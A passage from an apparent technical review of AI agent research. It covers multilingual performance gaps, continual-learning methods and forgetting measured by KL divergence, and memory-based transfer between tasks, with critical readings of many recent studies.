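Searching is harder too. On shopping tasks, where agents search a product catalogue, Kuang and colleagues found that agents working in low-resource languages made 1.3 to 1.8 times as many tool calls as in English. Tool calls increased little on food delivery and travel booking tasks. The researchers suspect that the agents repeated searches because their search terms often failed to match the catalogue.

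Performance drops further when a document is in a different language from the request. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) reports tests of 20 models in which the instruction, the content and the reply could each be in English, Spanish or Chinese. The average score was 0.83 when all three languages matched. It fell to 0.75 when only the content was in another language, as when a Spanish speaker asks in Spanish about an English document and wants a Spanish answer, and to 0.69 when only the reply had to be in another language.

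Many agents also switch to English while they work. Kuang and colleagues found that when agents strayed from the user's language, 91% of the switches were to English, often in a short remark before a tool call. It is less clear whether thinking in a mixture of languages causes failures. Hofman and colleagues examined GAIA tasks that their agent solved in English but failed in every other language, and in 86% of these the English plan was closest in meaning to the instruction. This comparison favours English because they chose only tasks the agent had solved in English and measured closeness to the English wording.

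Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many languages need more tokens than English to say the same thing. In Kuang and colleagues' low-resource group, the same fixed instructions took 1.9 to 2.5 times as many tokens as in English. Total input roughly doubled, although the conversations had about as many turns. The extra tokens raise the cost and can fill the model's limited space for text before the agent finishes. In Caciolai and colleagues' tests of open models, up to 44% of runs in Hindi and 34% in Japanese hit a limit of 131,000 tokens. They rescored the runs that had failed for this reason with a larger limit, so their results understate the problem for a company that can't raise the limit.

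### Remedies and their side effects

Translating the request into English first recovered about half of the loss that Hofman and colleagues measured. Success on GAIA rose from 35.8% to 42.0%, and the attack success rate fell from 47.3% to 40.4%. When they let the agent decide whether and how to translate, which is closer to letting it reason in English, GAIA success was 40.9% and the attack success rate was 43.3%. Some of the remaining gap on GAIA must come from the faulty translations that Kim and colleagues later corrected, because a second translation can't repair those errors.

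Luo and colleagues compared three fixes for tool calls. Telling the model to write arguments in English helped, but models often ignored the instruction. Translating the arguments afterward worked better, and translating the whole request beforehand generally worked best, because the translator could see the context. None raised performance to the level seen in English, partly because a translator may choose a synonym that the tool doesn't accept. In Igbo, translation helped little and sometimes increased errors.

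A harness can also convert arguments with a fixed table. Nguyen and colleagues built software that lets the agent work with local names and converts them to the English values before each call. Agents using it made fewer than one argument error per 100 turns, compared with about six of each of the two most common types of policy error. The table's effect is unknown because they did not run the same tasks without it, but these figures suggest that correct arguments would not recover most of the loss.

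Further training produced the largest gains but also the clearest harm. Chauhan and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to imitate correct tool calls in Spanish, which raised the share of fully correct calls from 32% to 67%. However, the model's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 70.8% to 62.2% in English and from 62.0% to 57.2% in Japanese, a mild case of the forgetting that further training can cause. Reinforcement learning with GRPO, the algorithm used in the previous section's experiments, raised the share of fully correct calls only to 55% but left the English mathematics score almost unchanged at 70.4%.

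The Spanish training also affected languages that were not part of it. On tools mostly new to the model, the share of calls with arguments in the right language rose from 42% to 63% in French and from 39% to 57% in Italian, but fell from 55% to 53% in Dutch, a small decline that may be chance. Broader training data might avoid such side effects. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, trained models on tasks involving real tools from 40 countries and report the largest improvements on requests in languages other than English.

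### Confidence and the decision to ask

An agent that is less accurate in Thai than in English should ask for help more often in Thai, but it can do so only if its confidence falls along with its accuracy. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured expected calibration error in more than 100 languages. This measure groups answers by the model's confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For Llama 3, it was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in other languages. The refund agent in Portugal underestimated its chance of error by a similar amount, 21 points, so a gap this large can easily stop an agent from asking when it should. However, the measure doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, and an underconfident agent would ask too often.

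Zhou and colleagues trace the problem partly to the model's final layer, which English-centred training has shaped. They obtained better estimates from slightly earlier layers without retraining the model. A company that uses a model through a provider's interface usually has no access to those layers and may have to rely on the model's stated confidence. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared several ways of measuring confidence in seven languages and found that stated confidence was the least reliable. The most reliable signal was the probabilities that a model assigned to its possible answers. English was the best calibrated language overall. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites earlier work in which checked examples in several languages partly reduced the errors.

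Those studies mainly tested answers to questions, but some of Caciolai and colleagues' tasks contain an ambiguity that the agent should raise with the user before it acts. All seven models did worse on these tasks outside English, and Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 71.6% to 59.7%. In one task the user says "Delete my contact from the US", but the phone holds two American contacts. In English, Claude asked which one to delete in all three attempts. In Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian, where nouns don't have to show whether they are singular or plural, it deleted both contacts and failed every attempt.

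Caciolai and colleagues classify this as a translation defect, because the translated request no longer shows that the user meant one person. But a Chinese speaker who meant one person might well write the same sentence, so a deployed agent would face the same ambiguity. The agent would be safer if it asked whenever a deletion request matched more than one item, whatever the grammar suggests.

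## Updating a model's weights one domain after another

A deployed agent faces one change after another. The washing machine company that opened in Portugal may open in Poland next year, and an update for Poland shouldn't undo the one for Portugal. In July 2026, a team led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, compared eight ways of making such updates in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*. Most of the tests used Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model with 8 billion weights, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

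Each method goes through a fixed series of stages. At each stage, it receives training examples and may change the model's weights, instructions or stored data. The researchers then test the result on every stage, including later ones, and record the scores in a table with one row for the original model and one for each update. The formulas for forward and backward transfer summarise this table.

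### The eight methods

Two of the methods leave the weights unchanged and rewrite the text that the model reads before every task. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a short prompt and runs it on a few tasks. A language model then uses the transcripts, scores and error messages to diagnose the failures and propose a new prompt. If the new prompt scores higher on those tasks, GEPA adds it to a pool and tests it on a larger validation set. The next round starts from a prompt that did best on at least one validation task, so a prompt with one unusual strength can survive. In one case, a one-line instruction to write a search query grew into a page of advice, such as searching for the wider region when the first document covers only a small parish. With Qwen3-8B, GEPA beat reinforcement learning by an average of 6% over six tasks and needed up to 35 times fewer attempts, but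 it optimised for one task at a time.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, a method that keeps a playbook of separate items. A model attempts a task, draws lessons from it, and turns them into small edits to the playbook. Each item has a count of how often it helped or misled the model. Zhang and colleagues chose small edits after they saw an agent rewrite its notes in full and shrink them from 18,282 tokens to 122 in one step. The agent's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had reached without notes.

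Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model's weights to reproduce example answers. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the model writes its own answers and a better-informed copy of the model corrects them (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*). GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, compares several attempts at the same task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it to avoid training a second network to predict rewards. The standard version also penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy (see the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

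The Berkeley team gives conflicting descriptions of the fourth method, SDPO. They cite *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), where SDPO stands for self-distillation policy optimisation. In that paper's method, the model attempts a task and receives feedback, such as an error message. The same model then rereads its attempt alongside the feedback and re-estimates how likely each token is. If it wrote a function that lists the numbers up to n and the feedback is "Don't include n", it lowers the probability of the code that sets the end of the list. Training moves the model toward these revised probabilities. GRPO, by contrast, gives every token in an attempt the same credit or blame.

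The Berkeley team instead describe SDPO as "sequential DPO". DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. The team's appendix describes this kind of training, pairing high-scoring attempts with low-scoring ones, but their conclusions group SDPO with the distillation methods. If the appendix is accurate, their SDPO results are evidence about preference training, and only SDFT tests self-distillation.

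The last two methods compress material into a form the model can reuse. Cartridges freezes the weights and trains a block of internal state, the size of 2,048 tokens, that the model reads before each question. In-place TTT adjusts some weights while the model reads an input, then resets them before the next input.

### Tool use, then finance, then biology

To test unrelated domains, the researchers trained the model to make tool calls, then to answer numerical questions about financial reports, then to answer biology questions. Each stage had 500 training examples. Each task had its own answer format, and a right answer in the wrong format scored zero.

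GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE followed the same pattern a little less severely. SDFT was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above the original model's. SDPO also finished above the original in finance and biology. SDFT and SDPO both kept tool use near 55–60%. They probably preserved the skill without improving it, since Hübotter and colleagues measured 57.5% for the untrained model on questions from the same tool-use dataset. The two compression methods stayed flat or declined.

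GEPA's loss is easier to reverse than forgetting in a network because the weights never changed, so restoring the finance prompt would restore the finance score. The biology stage started from the finance prompt but rewarded only biology answers, so nothing stopped the optimiser from deleting advice about financial reports or the instruction about their answer format. A company could avoid this by keeping one prompt per domain, if the harness can tell which domain a request belongs to. *RIZZ* (2026) automates this by keeping separate playbooks for different families of tasks, routing each request to one of them, and moving a rule into the shared playbook only when there is evidence for it across families.

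These scores are too uncertain to rank methods with similar results. The tests had 50 questions on tool use, 128 on finance and 68 on biology, and a score of 57% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The researchers also used training steps for SFT that were a tenth the size of those for the other weight-training methods, because SFT collapsed with larger ones. Smaller steps usually reduce both forgetting and learning, so SFT's results depend partly on the step size.

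### When the world changes and the task stays the same

To test a second kind of change, the researchers used copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. At each of three stages, the methods trained on 500 facts whose recorded value had changed since the previous copy, such as a twin city of São Paulo. A separate set of 50 unchanged facts, such as the place where Jibra'il Dallal died, showed whether the updates damaged other knowledge. The test can therefore reveal both forgetting and catastrophic memorizing, which is the failure to drop outdated knowledge.

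GEPA did best on changed facts, answering 18% correctly in the first stage and 24% in the third, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 32% to 26%. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 30% to 15%. The researchers concluded that pulling a model toward its earlier beliefs had corrupted facts that should have stayed the same. GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the original model on changed facts. With 50 test questions, GEPA's loss equals three questions and GRPO's gain less than one.

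The conclusion about SDFT did not hold in a cleaner test. Many Wikipedia edits only reformat an entry or reorder a list, so a model has nothing sensible to learn from them. In an appendix, the Berkeley team removed such edits and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. The damage to unchanged facts disappeared, but SFT and SDFT still learned none of the changed ones. Only SDPO and GRPO improved, scoring about 0.22 out of 1 on the last set, compared with 0.17 for the original model. This was a single run, so it is modest evidence that reinforcement learning handles replaced facts better.

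Drift in the finance domain was slower. The model read companies' annual reports, one filing year at a time from 2015 to 2020, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse at predicting later years. SDFT appeared to do best, reaching about 62% on future years while staying at 50% on past ones, but this is weak support for the claim that self-distillation picks up lasting patterns. By the end of the series, the only future year left was 2020, with 50 filings, so the result amounts to 31 correct predictions where guessing would average 25. A model that favored one answer could do that well in any year when most shares moved the same way.

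### Chains of tasks that the agent alters itself

An agent also changes the conditions it works under. In a simulated Gmail, for example, the agent had to create a label, rename it, and then apply it to a particular email. A mistake in the first step makes the third impossible. A program checked the app's state after each step, and the sequence counted as a success only if every step passed.

The researchers tested only two updates, each on a different model. An ACE playbook raised Qwen3-32B's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Before training, Qwen3-8B could not complete any chain longer than one step. After supervised fine-tuning on successful runs by larger Qwen models, it completed 40.0% of three-step chains, 20.0% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains.

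Experience clearly helped, but the experiment gives little evidence about forgetting because the researchers did not teach one app and then retest another. They also held out no chains when they built the playbook, so some of its gain may come from having seen the test chains. A larger context window would not by itself fix the decline on long chains. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's window is about eight times as large as DeepSeek-V3.2's, but its success on Gmail chains fell from 47% at one step to 7% at three, while DeepSeek's fell from 70% to 30%.

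### Distance from the original model

Why do some updates to the weights erase more than others? One explanation depends on how far an update moves the model's behaviour, which researchers measure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(original ‖ updated) = sum over all answers y of p(y) × ln[p(y) ÷ q(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, and q(y) is the probability that the updated model gives it. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically and large if the updated model rarely gives answers that the original often gave. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Swapping the two models usually changes the value.

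Suppose a customer service model can send three replies to a request, two of them correct.

| Reply | Original model | Updated model A | Updated model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in a short style | 60% | 85% | 1% |
| Correct, in a formal style | 10% | 14% | 98% |
| Wrong | 30% | 1% | 1% |
| Divergence from the original | 0 | 0.78 nats | 3.25 nats |

Both updated models are right 99% of the time. Model A still tends to give short replies, as the original did, while model B adopted a style the original seldom used. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that an update like model B's causes more forgetting, even of skills unrelated to customer service.

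Researchers trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, some with SFT and some with GRPO, leaving out GRPO's usual penalty for divergence from the original model. They then tested general knowledge, reasoning and programming. Among versions equally skilled at the new task, those trained with SFT had forgotten more than those trained with GRPO. A curve based on divergence from the original model accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. Developers can measure this divergence using only questions from the new task, without any old test data.

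Shenfeld and colleagues ran a much smaller experiment to separate the effect of divergence from the choice of algorithm. They first trained a network to recognise pictures of clothing and to label each handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all counted as correct, so many perfect solutions existed at different distances from the starting network. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whereas measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for 34% to 58%.

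In this simple task, Shenfeld and colleagues could also calculate an ideal supervised dataset, with labels that were always correct and required the smallest possible divergence from the original model. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning protects old skills by ending up close to the original model, and that supervised training can do the same with the right data. However, nobody can calculate such a dataset for open-ended work, and Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a large divergence on one task damages performance on another.

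Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model because it builds on answers the model already gives. In the table, the original model writes six correct short replies for every correct formal one. If training reinforces whichever correct replies the model produces, both kinds become more common in about that ratio, which leads to model A. SFT on a formal handbook leads to model B.

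### Answers from the model itself

On-policy data consists of training examples generated by the model being trained. In *Retaining by Doing* (2026, first released in October 2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues found that such data protects old skills, but they doubted that divergence fully explains the effect. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points. Losses are averages over tasks the model did not train on, and negative losses are small improvements.

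| Training task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 71% in *RL's Razor*, which comes from a fitted curve. Chen and colleagues also pooled tasks with divergences from 0.4 to more than 1,250 and estimated each divergence from 100 examples, which would weaken any correlation.

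Their individual results, which cover two small models on three tasks, are more informative. For each of the six cases, they compare GRPO with two kinds of SFT, one using a larger model's answers and the other using the small model's own correct answers, collected before training. GRPO had the lowest divergence and the least forgetting in all six cases. Between the two kinds of SFT, though, the one with higher divergence forgot less in four cases. Divergence separates reinforcement learning from supervised training well, but it is a poor predictor of which of two supervised runs will cause more forgetting.

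Other parts of GRPO seem to matter less than the source of the answers. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty for divergence and saw little change, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. When they used REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, models usually learned less than with GRPO but still forgot far less than with SFT. The experiments in *RL's Razor* had similar results. Rewarding the model's own correct answers protected old skills even without any penalty for wrong ones, while training against wrong answers from another model did not help.

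After SFT on its own correct answers to general knowledge questions, a 1-billion-weight Llama model lost 34.6 points elsewhere. This is surprising because *RL's Razor* proves that sampling a model's answers and keeping only the correct ones gives the always-correct distribution closest to the original. The proof describes an ideal distribution, but the model trained twice on at most five fixed answers per question and may have learned to imitate those particular answers. Its divergence was 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers before each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent. This takes less computation than generating answers at every step, so it may be the most practical lesson of the two papers for a developer who already uses SFT.

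On-policy training doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its old skills. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, even reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did. GRPO also caused some of the losses in the experiments with four text environments, where training in the simulated household weakened a Llama model's earlier skill in the online store. In *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models in the reverse order, first in the household, then in the store, then on a search task. With reinforcement learning, two 3-billion-weight models lost an average of only 1.47 points from their best scores on the earlier tasks. When the researchers used SFT on four mathematics topics in turn, the Qwen model lost 42.41 points and the Llama model lost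 4.39, so the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of method.

### Self-distillation step by step

GRPO needs a way to score answers, but many companies only have examples of good work. SDFT turns those examples into on-policy data. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The developer picks a task and an expert's answer to it.
2. The model acts as the student. It sees only the task and writes its own answer.
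3. The same model acts as the teacher. It sees the task and the expert's answer, along with a request to respond in its own way. At each point in the student's answer, it gives a probability for every possible next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.
5. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, as a moving average, and the next round begins.

This works only if the teacher is accurate and close to the student. Shenfeld and colleagues checked both on a tool-use dataset with a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model. The model solved 42% of the problems without help and all of them when shown the expert's answer. The teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT on the same expert answers. The teacher can therefore roughly substitute for the ideal dataset, which could be calculated only for the digit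 task.

When one model learned science questions, tool use and medicine in sequence, SDFT preserved each skill while the model learned the next, whereas with SFT each skill declined as soon as training moved on. SDFT's full benefit depended on training on the student's own answers. Training on answers that the teacher had written in advance worked better than ordinary SFT but worse than SDFT. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) gives a theoretical reason, using a simplified model in which reasoning follows paths through a graph. In this model, self-distillation changes only a few points in the graph, while SFT pushes the probability of old correct paths toward zero wherever they conflict with the new task.

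SDFT also taught the model about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its original training. The model answered 89% of questions fully correctly after SDFT and 80% after SFT. On questions that used the facts indirectly, the scores were 98% and 80%. These results seem to conflict with the cleaned Wikipedia test, where the model learned nothing from SDFT. The disasters may have been easier to learn because they were new to the model, so it had no old answers to replace. The disaster training set was also about five times as long as the source articles, whereas the Berkeley team made a single pass over 500 facts, or about 16 weight updates. The team lists 50 validation facts separately from the 500 training facts but doesn't say whether the two sets overlap. If they don't, the model had no chance to learn the answers.

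The Berkeley team also changed the teacher, using the model from the end of the previous stage instead of a moving average. This probably mattered less, because in Hübotter and colleagues' tests of the original SDPO, accuracy on programming problems was 48.8% with a fixed teacher and 49.3% with a moving average. Those tests also show that self-distillation from feedback can preserve old skills. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's programming score from 27.9% to 48.8%, while its average on unrelated tests fell from 43.5% to 42.4%. GRPO reached 41.2% on programming and 41.8% on the unrelated tests.

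SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. The teacher sometimes begins with a phrase like "Based on the text...", and the student may copy it even though it has no text in view. Ignoring the first few tokens during training mostly fixes this. More fundamentally, SDFT has trouble with large changes in behaviour, such as teaching a model to reason step by step when it didn't before, because its updates stay close to the original model.

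### What an 8-billion-parameter model can show about larger ones

The Berkeley team caution that their results are not a definitive ranking and that larger models, or models with reasoning enabled, may behave differently. There is direct evidence that self-distillation works better in larger models, since the teacher has to understand the example it sees. On science questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-weight model, but four points better with 7 billion weights and seven points better with 14 billion. The original SDPO's advantage over GRPO also grew with model size. If the trend continues, self-distillation would suit frontier models better than the Berkeley comparison suggests, but the models in these experiments were far smaller.

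The link between divergence and forgetting is just as uncertain at that scale. Shenfeld and colleagues tested language models with 3 billion weights, Chen and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion, and both describe larger models as an open question. A stronger model might have more room to store a new skill without disturbing an old one, or it might have more skills to forget.

Some of the causes don't depend on the model's size. An optimiser that scores a prompt only on biology questions can drop its advice about finance without lowering the score, however capable the model that reads the prompt. Training any model on a supervised dataset in an unfamiliar style changes it more than training it on its own correct answers would. A company can test for both problems with the Berkeley team's table, which requires only scores and so works even if the company can't see the model's weights.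 But the company would need larger tests, because around a score of 80%, the margin of error is about 11 points with 50 questions and 2.5 points with 1,000.

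## Stored experience from one task used on the next

An agent that stores its experience in external memory can still forget, even though its weights stay frozen, because many memory systems have a size limit and overwrite old entries. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, tested frozen models that kept a file of strategies for mathematics problems. After the models had built up the file on counting, prealgebra and number theory, their average accuracy on those topics was 83.9%, and it fell to 81.6% after they updated the file for geometry. When the researchers protected entries with a record of success, it fell only to 83.3%. These differences are small, but a related experiment suggests how such losses happen. The agent in that experiment could store at most 30 skills and dropped the ones it used least when it ran out of room. After a change of topic, those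 tend to be the skills for the old topic.

A memory that keeps every entry avoids this loss, but the agent still has to find the right entry and judge whether it applies.

### Putting a bowl away, with and without washing it

Hu and colleagues tested a memory of this kind in ALFWorld, the simulated household, with an agent that ran on a frozen Qwen model. The agent worked through 200 placing tasks ("put X in Y") and then 200 cleaning tasks ("put a clean X in Y"), which require washing the object first. After each task, whether it had succeeded or failed, the agent added an entry to its memory. Before each new task, a keyword search picked the entry with the most similar task, and the harness added that entry to the model's instructions.

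The researchers then tested the agent on 100 new cleaning tasks and compared it with an agent that had practised only on cleaning tasks. The difference in their performance is the forward transfer from the first agent's earlier training.

They tried two forms of memory. A full record contains every action the agent took and everything the environment returned, typically over 20 to 50 turns. Abstract advice consists of about three general lessons that a language model draws from such a record, such as that countertops and tables are the best places to look for bowls and cups. They also ran the experiment in BabyAI, a grid world. There the agent first practised a mixture of going to objects, picking them up and opening doors, then had to find a named object. The table shows percentage success rates on the later task.

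| Form of memory | ALFWorld, practice on later task only | ALFWorld, practice on both | BabyAI, practice on later task only | BabyAI, practice on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full records | 80.5 | 71.0 | 53.5 | 46.0 |
| Abstract advice | 65.5 | 72.0 | 46.0 | 55.0 |

In ALFWorld, practice on placing tasks lowered the score on cleaning tasks by 9.5 points for the agent with full records and raised it by 6.5 points for the agent with abstract advice. The pattern was the same in BabyAI, with a loss of 7.5 points and a gain of 9.0. The two ALFWorld agents still ended up level, because full records had been 15 points better than advice when the agent practised on cleaning tasks alone. Both scored far above the 54% achieved without memory. A company that compared memory designs on a single kind of task would choose full records, then lose the advantage once the agent's work became more varied.

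A full record of a past task can mislead an agent. In one failed attempt, the task was to put a clean bowl in the fridge, and the search returned the record of a placing task in which the agent had successfully put a bowl away. That task hadn't required washing, so the record had no washing step. The agent found a bowl on the dining table, reasoned that it was probably clean because a dining table is a clean surface, carried it straight to the fridge and failed. It had taken the word "clean" into account, but deciding that the bowl already met the requirement let it keep following the record. An agent that had practised only on cleaning tasks washed the bowl first, and so did the agent with abstract advice.

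Abstract advice carries this danger too. One lesson that Hu and colleagues give from a placing task is to take an object directly to its destination after picking it up, which is wrong for a cleaning task. Advice probably does less damage because it leaves the agent to work out most of the steps, whereas a record supplies a complete sequence to copy. Both forms were searchable by the same task instructions, so better search is unlikely to explain the difference.

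The harm fell on the tasks that the agent couldn't do without memory. It solved 54 of the 100 cleaning tasks without memory. Practice on placing tasks raised the success rate of the agent with full records by 4.6 points on those 54 tasks, but cut it by 26.1 points, or 12 tasks, on the other 46. The agent depends more on the records its search returns when a task is hard. It also has the most reason to ask a person about hard tasks, but a misleading record gives it a plausible plan to follow instead.

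The order of the tasks also mattered. When the agent practised cleaning first, full records lowered its success on placing tasks by only half a point, because an agent that washes a bowl unnecessarily still puts it in the fridge. The later placing tasks caused some forgetting, reducing success on cleaning tasks by 5.5 points with full records and 3.5 with advice, even though the memory still held every entry about cleaning.

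Most of these differences are uncertain on their own because there were only 100 test tasks and two runs of each experiment. If we treat every attempt as independent, the gain of 6.5 points has a margin of error of about 9 points, and the loss of 9.5 points is barely larger than its margin. The difference between full records and advice is better supported, at 16 points in ALFWorld and 16.5 in BabyAI, with margins of roughly 12 and 14.

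### Smaller entries and more frequent searches

Hu and colleagues also tested whether storing advice in smaller pieces helps. In the experiments above, the lessons from one task formed a single bundle. In another version, each lesson was a separate entry with its own description of when to use it, and the search returned the three best matches. The results in BabyAI depended on the order of the tasks.

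| Order of practice | Storage | Later task only (%) | Both tasks (%) | Forward transfer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks, then finding | Bundled | 46.0 | 55.0 | +9.0 |
| | Separate | 32.0 | 47.0 | +15.0 |
| Finding, then mixed tasks | Bundled | 65.5 | 73.0 | +7.5 |
| | Separate | 75.5 | 74.5 | −1.0 |

Separate storage helped in one direction and hurt in the other when judged by forward transfer, but the final scores rank the designs the opposite way in both cases. Its largest forward transfer, 15 points, was so high because it started from a low score. It still finished that run 8 points behind bundled storage and slightly below the 49% that the agent scored with no memory.

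Performance started low because finding tasks all have similar wording and lead to similar lessons, so the search kept returning the same few entries. In one analysis, 240 retrievals produced only 13 different lessons. Practice on the mixed tasks added some variety. But after the agent moved on to finding tasks, its success on the mixed tasks dropped by 10 points, because near-identical entries about searching rooms crowded older entries out of the search results, though these were still in memory. There was no drop with bundled storage.

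Searching more often was more useful in ALFWorld. When the agent looked up separate lessons every four steps instead of once at the start, it solved 79.5% of cleaning tasks after practising on those alone and 78.0% after practising on both kinds. The second figure is the best of any design after both kinds of practice. In one task, when the agent needed to clean an egg, it retrieved the lesson that it could do so only at a sink. Frequent searches brought no such benefit in BabyAI's finding tasks, where the agent does much the same thing from start to finish.

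### Where full records work well

Other researchers have found that agents do well with their unedited history. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models and found that simply keeping past experience in the model's context worked better than systems designed to manage memory. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested a small Qwen model on series of 21 to 44 tasks, with each series confined to one environment, such as a single code repository or database. Showing the model its earlier attempts raised its average success rate on new tasks from 28.8% to 49.4%.

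This fits the ALFWorld results, in which full records worked better as long as the agent practised on one kind of task. In a single repository or database, a command that worked before will probably work again. Even so, Mirtaheri and colleagues saw a milder form of the mistake with the bowl. Agents that could see their past attempts needed fewer lookups, but they often skipped inspecting the new task or checking their answer. Training the weights on the same attempts with GRPO restored some of these checks and raised the average to 51.6%.

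### Following a belief from one level to the next

In experiments like these, researchers use an agent's scores to infer what it has learned. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, Wu, Passenger and Song (2026) could read it directly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has seven actions with uninformative names. The only feedback is a score that rises when the player clears a level. The next level has a new layout and often new objects or a new way to win, so a belief that was correct on one level can be false on the next. An earlier version of the agent cleared the first level of one game on the theory that it could push boxes, then failed the second because it relied on the same theory.

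The agent kept nothing between turns except files. The harness logged every action and every resulting grid, and the agent had to write scripts to extract anything from the log, including the current state of the game. It also wrote notes in plain text. Every belief it carried forward was therefore in a file that the researchers could date and compare with later files. Of the seven runs they studied, the three with Claude Opus 5 cleared 179 to 183 of the 183 levels, the one with the older Opus 4.7 cleared 116, and the three with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model cleared 34 to 42.

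Across 689 level changes, the agents abandoned 74% of the scripts they had already written and rewrote another 23%. Scripts called other scripts 630 times, but only 33 of those calls were to scripts from an earlier level, all in the Opus 5 runs. The scripts were hard to reuse because they contained details of the level they were written for. One began by setting the board to 19 rows and 19 columns, so it failed when the next level had a different board. Rewriting let the agent separate the game's rules from the level's details. In one game, it kept five functions that described how the game worked and replaced four that described the old level's pieces, layout and goal.

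Discarding so many scripts didn't hold the agent back. The run that cleared every level also discarded 74% of its scripts, and it could do so safely because the log still contained the evidence behind them. The scoring also encouraged discarding scripts, since it counted actions in the game but not the computing needed to rebuild them, which a company would have to pay for.

The agent only ever added to its notes. In one game it wrote that the player occupied two cells, then added a section correcting this to one cell. Eighty actions later it added another section changing it back to two. The original belief was right and the correction was wrong, but both stayed in the file, 65 lines apart, neither marked as withdrawn. The agent could settle such contradictions by checking the log, but many business agents have no complete record to check, or no time to read it.

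The clearest case of negative transfer came from a game called m0r0, in which the player has to bring two markers together and the horizontal control is mirrored. The action that brings the markers together on level 4 moves them apart on level 5, and the direction flips back on level 6. All three Opus 5 runs used the level 4 direction on level 5, where it was wrong. One run had stored the direction as a fixed value. It corrected the value, then used the new one on level 6, where it was wrong again. The other two rewrote their scripts to take the direction as a parameter, which the agent had to supply each time it ran the script. On level 6 they tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions.

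Correcting the value fixed the last mistake, but making it a parameter was more useful because it recorded that the direction can change. Wu and colleagues point out that none of the notes did this. The agents wrote down the current direction as a fact under each level's heading and never wrote that they should check it on every level. A plain-text note could include that instruction, though. The washing machine company's agent could replace "returns close after 30 days" with an instruction to look up the return period for the customer's country.

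The evidence for this repair is thin, since it comes from three runs of one game. The agents also don't reliably discover it. In another game, a Qwen run started with a script that took the step size as a parameter, then rewrote it with fixed numbers for the next level. The mistake also did little harm, since the run that got the direction wrong twice was the one that cleared all 183 levels, and it had the highest efficiency score of the seven. In a game, an agent can press a control and see at once which way it works, but an agent that refuses a valid refund may never learn that it was wrong.

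### Lessons from other kinds of programming

*Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between tasks that differ more than levels of one game. It used six programming benchmarks, ranging from short competition problems to repairs in large code repositories and attempts to replicate astrophysics research. For each task, the agent received three memory entries, all from other benchmarks. The table shows the results for GPT-5-mini, in per cent.

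| Memory from other benchmarks | Solved in at least one of three attempts | Average success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 43.5 |
| Full records of commands and results | 53.4 | 43.8 |
| Selected commands | 53.8 | 44.9 |
| Summaries of what happened and why | 54.6 | 45.1 |
| General insights | 56.0 | 45.4 |

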